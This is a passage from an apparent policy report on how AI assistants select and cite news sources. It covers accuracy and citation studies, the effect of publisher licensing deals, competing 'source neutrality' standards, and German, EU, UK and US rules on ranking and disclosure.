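Assistants have since become much better at answering questions about the news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had just published in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The table shows how often each model was right, cited any source, and cited the BBC.

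| Model | Correct answers | Answers with a citation | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | Unclear, as many links hide the site |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | Unclear, as many links hide the site |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

The scores would be lower in ordinary use. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. Newer models have also replaced several of the models tested.

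Models that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 cited something in nearly every answer but ranked fifth of the six models in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. With so few models, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, but a citation is a poor sign that an answer is right.

GPT-5 and Claude answered most of the questions correctly while almost never citing the BBC, so they must have found the same facts elsewhere. Suzgun and colleagues think this is because the BBC restricts crawlers and has made legal threats, and that Grok may have cited the BBC more often because of looser crawling. Khan and colleagues' models ranked the BBC highly, but a high ranking makes little difference if the assistant can't reach the pages.

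The best argument that deals could improve accuracy is that 71.5% of the errors occurred when the system had found nothing useful or had found a page on the same topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. A licence or a partner feed could give the system access to the right page, though this would help most when no other site has the same information.

A citation can mislead even when the cited page supports the answer, as some questions in Hindi showed. The models were right 79% of the time in Hindi, against 89% to 91% in the other languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question drew on a BBC Hindi article that put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. The models answered from English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%. A reader who opened one of those pages would have found the answer confirmed,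 even though the question was about the figure in the BBC article.

A feed also makes no difference if the assistant doesn't search. CJR's *AI chatbots can search the Web so why don't they* reports that the Tow Center put a question to ChatGPT on 5 January 2026, two days after the US attack on Caracas. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, but it had not done so when Wired tried the same prompt. CJR attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

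None of these newer tests compares licensed with unlicensed publishers. Researchers could do that by asking an assistant about exclusive stories, half from its partners and half from similar newspapers without deals, and checking both the answer and the link.

### What a reader can learn from a link

Suppose ChatGPT answers a question about a corporate fraud and links to the Financial Times. The reader can open the article, if the paywall allows it, and check whether it supports the answer. But the link doesn't show why ChatGPT used that newspaper. The Financial Times may have had the best report, or its contract with OpenAI may have made the full text available. A rival may have blocked OpenAI's crawlers, or the model may tend to pick the Financial Times because of its name.

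The link also doesn't show who did the reporting, since assistants often cite a copy or summary of another outlet's story. A label could disclose that OpenAI pays the newspaper, but not whether the payment affected the assistant's choice of source. Asking another company's assistant the same question helps only a little, because the two assistants also differ in their search systems and the sites they can access.

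## What source neutrality could require of an assistant

Readers can't tell from a link whether a deal affected the choice of source, so they depend on the AI company to choose fairly. *Source neutrality* is the principle that payment or ownership should not affect which sources an assistant picks. But people who call for it want different things, and an assistant can meet one of their demands while violating another.

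### Four standards and one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant how a new pension law affects people who retire next year. Two fictional newspapers, the Courier and the Herald, have explained the law equally well, but only the Courier has a licensing deal with the assistant's developer.

Under *payment-blind ranking*, payment can't affect how the assistant ranks the two articles. If the deal moved from the Courier to the Herald while the articles and their arrival times stayed the same, the ranking wouldn't change. The company also couldn't avoid the Courier to save on its fee for each citation.

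A looser version would let payment break ties. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023) distinguishes between values that override relevance, by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and values that complement it, by deciding the order when relevance doesn't. If payment may only complement relevance, the company can put the Courier first in a tie, and no reader gets a worse article. But if 10,000 people ask the question and the deal breaks the tie every time, the Courier gets all 10,000 top places, whereas a coin toss each time would give it about 5,000.

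*Equal access* lets any publisher put its articles into the index, or send them through a feed, on terms the company publishes. It doesn't govern how the articles are ranked. Arcep's *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French regulator for telecoms and press distribution, suggests borrowing from the French rules for digital newsstands, which must carry newspapers on reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, wants similar terms for developers of rival assistants, so that they can buy access to search indexes and licensed datasets. That could help another assistant use the Courier, but it wouldn't help the Herald get into this one.

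*Range* requires answers to draw on several outlets or viewpoints. Citing both newspapers is enough if the rule counts outlets. If both papers support the pension law, a rule about viewpoints would also require citing a critic, even if the critic's article were worse.

*Disclosure* allows the company any preference that it states openly. It could always put partners first, provided that users know.

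The table applies the standards to four things the assistant might do. Except where noted, it assumes that the Herald could have had a feed on the same terms as the Courier.

| What the assistant does | Payment-blind ranking | Equal access | Range of outlets | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites both papers, with the Courier first because of the deal | Breach | Met | Met | Met if the company says so |
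| Cites only the Courier, because its article came by feed before a crawler reached the Herald, which couldn't get a feed | Met | Breach | Breach | Met if the company says so |
| Cites only the Herald, because the Courier charges per citation | Breach | Met | Breach | Met if the company says so |
| Tosses a coin and cites one paper | Met | Met | Breach in each answer, met over many | Met |

The second row matters most for the existing deals, because a company can breach equal access in this way and still truthfully deny giving partners priority in ranking.

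### When only one text may appear in full

The standards conflict more sharply if the law treats the two articles differently. Suppose the licence lets the assistant show the Courier's whole article, including a table of retirement ages, but without a licence for the Herald's article it can safely offer only a short summary and a link. A ranking based on what helps the reader will then favour the Courier because of the deal, even though nobody made payment a factor in it.

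A strict believer in payment-blind ranking could ask the company to ignore the extra text and treat the Courier's article as if it were as short as the Herald's summary. That seems worse for readers, who might lose the table so that a rival newspaper isn't disadvantaged.

A better solution is equal access, in which the company offers the Herald the same licensing deal. But the Herald may refuse, and a licence is worth paying for because publishers are free to refuse. If it does, a rule requiring a range of outlets would push the company to use the work of a publisher that objects and may be suing it. A link alone might satisfy both the rule and the Herald, though it would give the reader little. Disclosing the deals would at least explain why one paper gets so much more space.

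A licence can also have the opposite effect. Resoneo found that some of OpenAI's licensees had a limit of 100 words per source, half the default. With that limit, a ranking that rewarded usable text would favour the Herald.

Under equal access, anyone who accepts the published terms can send articles, so content farms will too. The company then needs admission rules, such as requiring a real newsroom or a record of corrections, and whoever writes those rules is again deciding which outlets qualify.

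### The search neutrality debate

Most of these problems came up years ago in arguments about search engines. Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines systematically gave some sites prominence and excluded others, partly by design and partly by accident. Phillips-Brown explains that one cause was the heavy reliance of search engines of the time on counting links to a page, which favoured dominant voices over minority ones. Introna and Nissenbaum also doubted that the market would correct this. *Does Google shape what we know?* reports that they regarded the web as a public good and thought competition between search engines wouldn't necessarily give users access to less visible sites.

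The phrase "search neutrality" came out of a business dispute. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem, a British price-comparison site, fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. It still ranked high on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. Its founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, responded with a campaign for search results based solely on relevance.

In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2010) examined eight meanings of "search neutrality" and rejected them all. They included equal treatment of all websites, returning only correct results, maximising users' satisfaction, and a ban on search engines trading on their own account, according to a list in The Technium. He thought some were too vague to measure and others measured the wrong thing. Treating all sites equally makes no sense, because people use a search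 engine to tell sites apart. A regulator needs an objective standard, but search involves guessing what different users want.

In a passage excerpted in Goldman (2011), *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*, Grimmelmann was unimpressed by Foundem's success on other search engines: "That's their opinion. Google had a different one." OpenAI could give the same reply. If ChatGPT cites Time four times as often as Google's models do, the two companies may just disagree about Time. Comparing assistants can show that they differ, but other evidence is needed to show that the difference is unfair.

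Phillips-Brown goes further, arguing that neutral ranking is impossible. He defines a neutral search engine as one whose ranking depends only on its aim, usually relevance. But relevance has several dimensions. If someone searches for "hurricane", one page may explain in detail how hurricanes form, while another explains this in less detail but covers Hurricane Katrina, a more widely discussed topic. No weighting of detail against popularity is correct, so the search engine has to use some other value to choose. Knowing the searcher's purpose often helps, but a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to determine the weights.

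Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. In his example, a newspaper can interview one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six, each candidate has a one-in-six chance, but the chance that a Republican is chosen is two in three. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can't be neutral between both the candidates and the parties. An assistant faces the same choice if four of six suitable articles belong to one media group. It can treat the articles equally or the groups equally, so even a simple rule about range requires someone to decide what to count.

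### The case for a duty

Recent writers on assistants argue that users now give up more of the choice of sources than they did with search engines. Medienanstalt NRW's *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study for the media regulator of a German state, argues that people using an ordinary web search actively choose from a list of results, whereas a chatbot chooses the sources for them and they can influence the answer only by asking follow-up questions. Arcep's chairwoman, Laure de La Raudière, compares an assistant to a newsagent who summarises the papers instead of selling them, and asks what contracts he may have signed.

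Assistants also show users few sources. For Arcep's report, the French government's digital regulation experts (PEReN) put 800 questions to Mistral, Gemini and Perplexity through their APIs, 20 times each. The assistants typically cited three to seven sources per answer. Of the 9,206 domains they cited, the top 2% received about 49% of the citations. That concentration is weak evidence about news, because many of the questions were the kind a pupil might ask, such as how antibiotics fight infections, and the most-cited sites included Wikipedia and homework sites. Arcep also accepts that concentration may reflect quality. The small number of sources per answer is more relevant to news, since a newspaper that narrowly misses the list may get no link.

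Arcep also describes how a small advantage could grow. Partners that appear more often become better known and more attractive commercially. Other publishers reach fewer readers, which weakens their position in negotiating their own deals. If this happens, a preference that hardly affects any one answer could change which newspapers survive.

Finally, users can't inspect the ranking. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices", and 24% of people say they use AI to look for information every week. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, concludes that the design of these systems should be debated democratically and not left to companies alone. That is a good reason for the public to have a say, but it doesn't settle which of the four standards they should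 choose.

### The case against a duty

If every ranking depends on judgement, a neutrality rule might only replace the company's judgement with a regulator's. Grimmelmann thought this problem was worst when reformers wanted search engines to steer people towards views unlike their own. He said such steering wasn't neutral, because it assumed that some results were objectively correct.

A neutrality rule can also protect publishers of falsehoods. In December 2016, Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a page from the neo-Nazi site Stormfront denying it. Google replied that its algorithms calculated a page's relevance to the query. Phillips-Brown accepts that the page was relevant, because a denial bears on the question as much as the true history does. He considers the high ranking correct for a search engine that ranks only by relevance, and sees a move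 to engines that also rank by truth as a key step against misinformation. Google later stopped ranking the page highly. A rule requiring a range of viewpoints could bring such pages back unless it also had a test for accuracy. The Hamburg team's request for diverse sources led ChatGPT to a pro-Kremlin site, which suggests that AI assistants carry the same risk.

Website owners would exploit a neutrality rule too. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), a blog post announcing his chapter of the same name, Grimmelmann warned that spammers would love a uniform and fully transparent algorithm, and that poor sites would complain whenever better ones outranked them. In *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, Matt Cutts approvingly quoted Grimmelmann's conclusion that users rely on search engines to defend them against manipulative sites. Cutts led Google's work against web spam,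 so he had an interest in the argument, but assistants face the same problem because content farms now write pages for them as they once did for Google.

Manne and Wright raised the more basic question of whether search bias came from a market failure or did significant harm. If an assistant's sources are bad, people can use another assistant. This reply is weaker when the bias favours one good newspaper over another, because few users would notice or mind, as Yang's data suggested, even if the Herald lost its business as a result.

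These objections are powerful against the standard that requires a range of viewpoints, because someone has to decide which views deserve a place. They are much weaker against the standard of payment-blind ranking, because an auditor can check whether a payment changed the order of two articles without knowing the right order. The auditor can rank the same articles with and without the deal and compare the results.

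Grimmelmann himself listed stealth marketing among the legitimate issues that search engines raise. David Weinberger, a technology writer who shared his doubts in *Grimmelman non search neutrality*, still wanted assurance that companies weren't paying for higher placement unless the results were clearly labeled. In a licensing deal, the AI company pays the publisher instead, but readers would have a similar complaint if a hidden commercial arrangement decided what came first.

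The looser version of payment-blind ranking, which lets a deal settle close calls, is harder to judge. Phillips-Brown proposes asking whether any value that settles a close call is a legitimate reason in itself, and what ranking it produces. A deal does badly on the second question if it settles thousands of close calls the same way. To avoid this, a company could break ties by date or at random.

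### Separating the licensing and ranking teams

An AI company could keep the staff who sign deals apart from the staff who tune the ranking, much as newspapers separate advertising from reporting. This would help prevent a deliberate boost for partners and would stop a manager from asking engineers to avoid expensive sources.

The separation couldn't be complete, because the assistant needs access to a contract's terms to respect its limits on quotation and display. The company would have to let the software that displays articles use this information while keeping it out of the ranking. Other parts of the system would need protection too. Çetin and colleagues list training data, fine-tuning, system prompts, retrieval and output filters as points where a developer shapes answers, and a preference for partners could enter at most of them.

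An internal wall would not remove the advantages of a faster feed or a fuller text. It also would not stop a model from learning to favor a newspaper whose full articles had led to better answers in training. Outsiders would have to trust the company's claim that the wall existed.

### Labels on paid partners

A small mark beside the Courier's link could show that its publisher has a deal with the company. This would meet a minimal version of the disclosure standard and make such relationships harder to hide. Researchers could count the marks, which would make audits easier.

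Readers would learn less from a mark on partners' links, because it couldn't show them the Herald's missing article. Some might take the mark as a sign of quality rather than a warning, and Perplexity once considered a partner badge to attract clicks. If an AI company pays thousands of publishers, as Google does in Europe, the mark would appear on nearly every link and soon mean nothing. It would be more useful to tell readers what the deal does, for instance that it lets the assistant show the full article or that the company gives partners priority.

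### A public register of deals

A register would list each deal's parties, dates, websites and products, and whether it covers training, display or a feed. It could also show whether payment is fixed or depends on use, without revealing the amount. It wouldn't stop a company from favouring anyone, but it would let researchers know for certain who has a deal. Uncertainty about this has weakened nearly every study of the subject.

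PEReN tested whether the three assistants favoured news publishers that had partnerships with their developers. When a question didn't ask for a particular outlet, partners received between 0% and 3% of the citations. When the question asked for the partner's site, the share rose to 3.5% on one assistant, 5.9% on another and as much as 12% on the third. These figures don't show a strong preference for partners, but PEReN couldn't draw a firm conclusion because some agreements might not have started or might cover only other products. Start dates and a list of covered products would have resolved both uncertainties.

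Publishers and AI companies would object that competitors could use the details in negotiations. Leaving out the prices would address much of that objection, and the existence of most large deals is already public.

### IPPR's labels and collective licences

IPPR proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show where AI news answers come from and how they are shaped. According to Press Gazette, the labels would explain how the assistant selects sources, and users would have a more active choice about their answers. The European think tank interface also recommends such labels, along with rules on fair ranking and attribution.

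Besides marking partners, a label of this kind could show, for the pension question, that the assistant found eleven articles, used three, and couldn't open two because their publishers block it. Readers could then see that an outlet such as the BBC was missing, which a mark on the cited links can't show them. Assistants can also credit sources readily, since Bridgman and Owen found that they named the outlet in most answers when prompted to. But the company would write the label, so someone would have to check it, and people who seldom open links may not read labels either.

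The promised choice would need controls that change which sources the assistant uses. In PEReN's tests, the assistants returned a similar number and type of sources whether or not the user had asked for particular ones. A setting that added the Herald to a reader's preferred sources would be useless if it had as little effect as those requests.

Under collective licensing, IPPR's other main proposal, one agreement would cover many publishers, so a local paper could get terms it could never negotiate alone. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that he hoped all AI companies would deal with all publishers "at least at a base layer". If both the Courier and the Herald were covered, the deal could no longer explain why the assistant chose one over the other. Collective licensing would therefore prevent more of the harm critics fear than any label could.

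A common licence from a collective of publishers would still leave gaps. Larger publishers could sell faster feeds or richer archives separately, and the licence wouldn't cover publishers that refused to join. If the collective charged for each use, the assistant's developer would have a reason to prefer free pages to those of any member. The licence also wouldn't govern how sources are ranked, so the assistant could keep citing the same few newspapers.

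IPPR also wants public money for an AI news service led by the BBC. This would add another assistant rather than change the existing ones, and the BBC would have to decide how often the service should cite its own journalism.

### Access to retrieval logs

Vetted researchers could learn most from records of what an assistant retrieved. A useful log would include the search queries, every article the system considered, its rank and arrival time, how much of its text reached the model, and whether the answer cited it. Researchers could combine the log with a register to see where partners gain. If the Herald's article was missing from the candidates, the cause would be access. If it was there but ranked below an equally good article from the Courier, researchers could look for a pattern across thousands of similar pairs.

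Researchers couldn't prove from logs alone that payment caused the pattern, so they would also need to run tests. For example, they could repeat a search with the information about deals removed, or swap the newspapers' names to check for a learned preference. These tests could be run in a closed environment, so the company wouldn't have to publish its ranking rules.

Privacy and manipulation are the main difficulties. People tell assistants about their health and their marriages, so researchers should work with questions they wrote themselves or with logs from volunteers. Marketers would study any public log for ways to promote their clients. One reader of Grimmelmann's post suggested a delay, arguing that spammers would have little use for old details of an algorithm. ChatGPT's search system changes so often that a delay of a few months might be enough.

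This kind of access would let outsiders detect favouritism after the fact, though it wouldn't directly prevent it. It would also let them check the company's other promises, including that its teams are separate and its labels are accurate, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

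## Legal duties on ranking and disclosure

Germany, the EU and Britain have rules on how search engines and similar services rank what they show, and US regulators have long told search engines to label paid results. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for search engines, shops and social networks, before AI assistants began choosing news sources. Whether the rules cover licensing deals depends on details such as who pays whom.

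Suppose that, when answering the pension question, the assistant puts the Courier's article ahead of the Herald's equally good one because of the licensing deal, and doesn't tell the user. Most rules on paid ranking assume that the website pays the search engine, whereas under a licensing deal the AI company pays the publisher.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach AI assistants? | Would it catch the hidden preference? |
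|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Media Treaty, sections 93 and 94 (Germany) | Intermediaries that carry journalism and have at least a million monthly users | Regulators applied it to Google and Perplexity in 2026 | Probably, if the preference is systematic and the links count as other people's content |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 (EU) | Search engines and online marketplaces | Probably, when they search the web | Only the silence, and only if the deal matters enough to the ranking |
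| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) (EU) | Companies designated as gatekeepers | Google's AI search features, but not ChatGPT | Possibly, under a general fairness clause |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for the largest | ChatGPT, from around the end of December 2026 | Not directly |
| Fair ranking requirement (UK) | Google | AI Overviews and AI Mode, from 17 December 2026 | Yes |
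| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 (US) | Most businesses | Yes | Only if the silence misleads users in a way that matters to them |

### Germany's media treaty

The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the 16 German states, regulates *media intermediaries*. These are online services, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's journalism without combining it into a single package. Section 93 requires them to publish the main criteria they use to select and present content, how much each counts, and how their algorithms work.

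Section 94 forbids intermediaries to discriminate against journalistic services whose visibility they strongly influence. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, without an objective reason, to help or harm a particular service, or if the criteria themselves systematically hinder certain services, directly or indirectly.

Suppose the assistant's developer lists relevance and date as its criteria but gives partners an undisclosed boost. The Herald could complain to a media authority that the developer departed from its published criteria. The developer might reply that the licence is an objective reason, for instance because it allows a fuller answer, but this wouldn't explain a boost for an article that is no more useful. If the developer openly listed partnership as a criterion, the Herald would have to show that the criterion itself hindered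 it. Losing a single tie wouldn't be enough in either case.

It is less clear whether the treaty's rules for intermediaries cover an assistant's citations. Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for the German media authorities, argue that the text of an AI answer is usually the developer's own content. A Munich court took the same view in May 2026, when it barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews. Oster and Busch argue that section 94 applies to the choice of links that merely suggest further reading, because these lead to someone else's content. In their view, it doesn't apply to links that support a particular statement, because these are part of the developer's own answer, much as a footnote is part of an essay.

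Oster and Busch expect most links to be for further reading, but the citations that researchers count in audits are often links attached to a statement. On this interpretation, the Herald could object to its place in a list of links below the answer, but not to the Courier's link beside the sentence on retirement ages, which more readers probably see. Oster and Busch think the purpose of section 94 fits AI answers well, but they doubt that courts would apply it beyond its wording, because German constitutional law requires a statutory basis for restrictions of this kind.

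Hartung reports in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* that the Commission on Licensing and Supervision (ZAK), the joint body of the 14 state media authorities, found that Google and Perplexity had both broken the treaty, including its ban on discrimination. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision assessment of Perplexity's AI chatbot* (2026) dates the Perplexity decision to 14 July. Both companies must stop hindering providers of journalism, publish the required information about selection, and name a representative who can receive legal documents.

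Reports differ on the legal reasoning. Hartung writes that ZAK classified the services as intermediaries, while The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* reports that it classified them as content providers. Both may be right about different parts of a service. ZAK's chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, said that the answer depends on how a service uses AI and that regulators have to examine each case.

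The reported complaint against Google was that its AI summaries made links to journalism less prominent. That complaint concerns Google's treatment of publishers as a group, so ZAK has not yet had to decide whether an assistant may favour one newspaper over another because of a deal. ZAK might also struggle to prove such a preference. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025), one of the 14 authorities, has demanded that intermediaries be required to help establish the facts and that regulators get powers to investigate, so that regulators can enforce section 94.

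The German states' broadcasting commission, the Rundfunkkommission (2025), concluded that the treaty needed amending in several places to cover AI services with legal certainty, and taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported in September that the states want a new treaty to regulate these services. Oster and Busch propose a separate category for AI search, with a duty to link sources and a ban on discriminating against journalism when generating an answer. This would close the gap for links that support a statement. They would also require assistants to make especially trustworthy providers, such as public broadcasters, easy to find, so the law would favour some sources. None of this is in force. Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026) reported that a related reform of media supervision was still a consultation draft on 10 November.

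### The EU's ranking disclosure rule

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation protects businesses that depend on online platforms and search engines. Article 5 requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those parameters. The regulation defines a search engine as a digital service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Oster and Busch think this definition covers AI search, because it applies whether or not the service also produces its own content.

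Under Article 5, if websites can improve their ranking through "direct or indirect remuneration", the search engine's provider must also describe how they can do so and what effect it has. The Courier pays the developer no money, but the regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, treat a business's acceptance of extra obligations as indirect remuneration if the practical effect is a better ranking. A newspaper that gave cheap access to its archive in return for priority might therefore have provided indirect remuneration.

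If the developer simply chose to favour its partners, only the general duty would apply, and only if partnership was one of the main parameters. A deal used only to break ties might not count as one. Even a company with a clear duty could meet it with a paragraph on a help page, which the person asking about pensions would probably never see. Article 5 doesn't forbid any preference that the company discloses.

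The regulation may also be repealed. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In October 2026 an automated legislative tracker, BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, still listed the package as under negotiation between Parliament and the member states' governments. Article 5 continues to apply until they adopt a repeal.

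Repealing the P2B Regulation would also affect the Digital Markets Act, whose definition of a search engine comes from that regulation. Göhsl (2026) argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that lawmakers would have to renegotiate the act first and should use the renegotiation to adapt it to AI.

Consumer law would fill only part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from showing consumers search results without disclosing payments made specifically to rank products higher. That rule suits a hotel that pays for the top place on a booking site, but it is a poor fit for a newspaper that receives money from an AI company, especially if the article is free to read and nobody is selling anything.

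### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on *gatekeepers*, large companies whose services connect many businesses with their customers. Article 6(5) bans gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and requires them to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to ranking. The definition of ranking covers prominence given by any technical means, even when a service shows only one result, so a chatbot's answer could count as ranking.

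By mid-2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI was not among them. ChatGPT has far more than the required 45 million monthly EU users, but the act presumes a company is a gatekeeper only if it also meets thresholds for business users and for turnover or market value. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that doesn't meet these thresholds. A designation covers particular services, so a gatekeeper's standalone chatbot isn't automatically included. AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Google Search, which is a designated service.

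If Google preferred the Courier because of a deal, the DMA's ban on self-preferencing wouldn't apply, since Google doesn't own the Courier. The Herald would have to rely on the general requirement of fair and non-discriminatory conditions. A hidden bonus for paid partners is hard to reconcile with fairness or transparency. But the DMA is meant to keep markets open to competitors, and Google might argue that a preference between two unrelated newspapers doesn't threaten that. Oster and Busch conclude that Germany may apply section 94 alongside the DMA, because the treaty is meant to protect media diversity instead.

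### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine* under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the responsibilities of online services. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That article gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting the extra duties that come with designation, while *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives January 2027.

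The act's coverage of AI answers is open to challenge. The act applies to services that pass on other people's content, and Oster and Busch argued in June that an answer is usually the developer's own. They still saw reasons to apply the act. They argued that lawmakers can't have meant to exclude services like ChatGPT, because the EU adopted the act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released it. They also noted that OpenAI already treated the act as binding. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

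Classification as a search engine puts ChatGPT outside the wording of Article 27, which addresses online platforms, a separate category in the act. The article requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that decides which items users see first. If it applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to disclose any deal that weighed heavily in the choice of sources.

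Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of their recommender system that doesn't use profiling, "in addition" to what Article 27 requires. Oster and Busch consider the mismatch a drafting error, since negotiators added search engines late, and think Article 38 should apply to search engines in full. Article 38 would do little for the Herald, because a boost for partners works the same way for every user, so an answer that ignored the user's profile would still put the Courier first.

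The duties on risk are more promising. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to media pluralism and to elections, and must consider how their algorithms contribute. A preference for licensed sources that drew away a large part of unlicensed newspapers' audience could be such a risk, but one unfair answer about pensions would not be. OpenAI would also make the first assessment itself, although independent auditors and the Commission would review it.

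The act could do more to expose a preference than to forbid it. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request data from very large services to study systemic risks. If the Commission's interpretation holds, they could ask for records of which articles ChatGPT retrieved and how it ranked them, which outside audits lack. A company can object to a request that would reveal trade secrets, and ranking rules could easily qualify. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission's supervision begins.

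An assistant also doesn't always behave like a search engine. In a survey of German chatbot users by Medienanstalt NRW, 67% of opening prompts on a political topic of the user's choice triggered a web search, but only 47% of follow-up prompts did. Oster and Busch hold that an AI system without access to the web isn't a search engine under the act. They were referring to whole products, such as the original ChatGPT, but there is similar doubt about whether the act's search engine rules cover an individual answer given without a search. A model might name the Courier from its training data, and rules about search results would be an awkward way to regulate such an answer.

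The EU's AI Act doesn't cover how AI assistants choose their sources. Hartung notes that since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot. The user would know that a machine had answered the pension question, but not why it had cited the Courier.

### Britain's rules for Google

The UK has the rule that best fits the test case. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allows the authority to impose tailored rules on it. The fair ranking requirement followed on 17 June 2026 and takes effect six months later. According to the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google may not take into account whether a publisher:

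- advertises on Google
- "has entered into other commercial or contractual arrangements with Google"
- has opted out of Google's AI features
- has exercised contractual or statutory rights against Google.

The rule comes close to requiring payment-blind ranking of unpaid results in ordinary search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google would break it by putting the Courier first because of a licensing deal, whichever side paid and whether or not Google told users. Google would also break the rule by ranking the Courier lower to save on a usage fee, or by punishing the Herald for suing.

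The requirement's exemption for "paid-for search results, features or content" could still cause trouble. It most naturally refers to advertising, but it doesn't specify who must have paid, and Google does pay for licensed articles. If Google could treat those articles as paid-for content, the exemption would negate much of the rule. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave the ban on considering contracts with little effect for publishers that Google pays.

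Another exception lets Google test a new search feature for up to six months without treating its own products and other companies' products alike. A publishers' association quoted in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* thought this gave Google too much freedom. However, the exception doesn't lift the ban on considering contracts, so Google couldn't use a trial to favour newspapers that have licensing deals with it.

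The CMA has also given publishers some ways to notice a problem. Google must explain how it ranks results and file regular compliance reports. It must announce significant changes at least 30 business days ahead if publishers could act to limit the effect on their ranking, and 15 business days ahead for other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Google doesn't have to show a publisher the ranking behind a particular answer, so the Herald would still need the CMA's help to prove that a contract had affected the ranking.

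Under a separate requirement imposed on 3 June, Google must let publishers keep their search content out of its generative AI, credit them clearly and accurately, and give them figures on how users engage with their work in AI search features. The CMA expects this to strengthen publishers' position when they negotiate content deals. The requirement may also affect which papers appear in answers. If the Herald withdraws its articles and the Courier licenses its own, AI Overviews can draw only on the Courier, even if the ranking is fair.

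Both requirements apply only to Google, and only in search. The CMA's definition covers AI features "offered within general search", which appears to leave out the separate Gemini app. ChatGPT isn't covered either, although the strongest evidence that licensed publishers have a lead concerns ChatGPT. If OpenAI favoured the Courier in Britain, the Herald couldn't invoke the fair ranking requirement.

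### Paid results and free speech in the United States

The United States has no general ban on biased ranking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. In June 2002, FTC staff advised search engine companies to clearly distinguish results with paid rankings, explain paid inclusion, and avoid misleading statements about how they chose results. In 2013, the staff repeated the advice because labels had become harder to notice, and added that it applied to newer forms of search such as voice assistants.

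Both letters are based on the view that people expect unpaid results to reflect relevance rather than money from a third party. In the test case, the third party receives the money. The letters would fit better if the Courier had accepted a lower fee in exchange for the top place, because the discount would then have been its payment for the position. *The Luring Test*, a 2023 FTC staff blog post, covers the case more directly. It advised that people should know if an AI product is steering them to a website because of a commercial relationship, and that description doesn't depend on who pays. But the letters and the post are staff guidance, so the FTC would still have to prove a breach of section 5.

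To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. Materiality is the harder element to prove here because both articles are equally good, and a reader who gets the right retirement age from the Courier may not care why its article came first. The case would be easier if the Courier's article were worse, or if its link led readers to a subscription.

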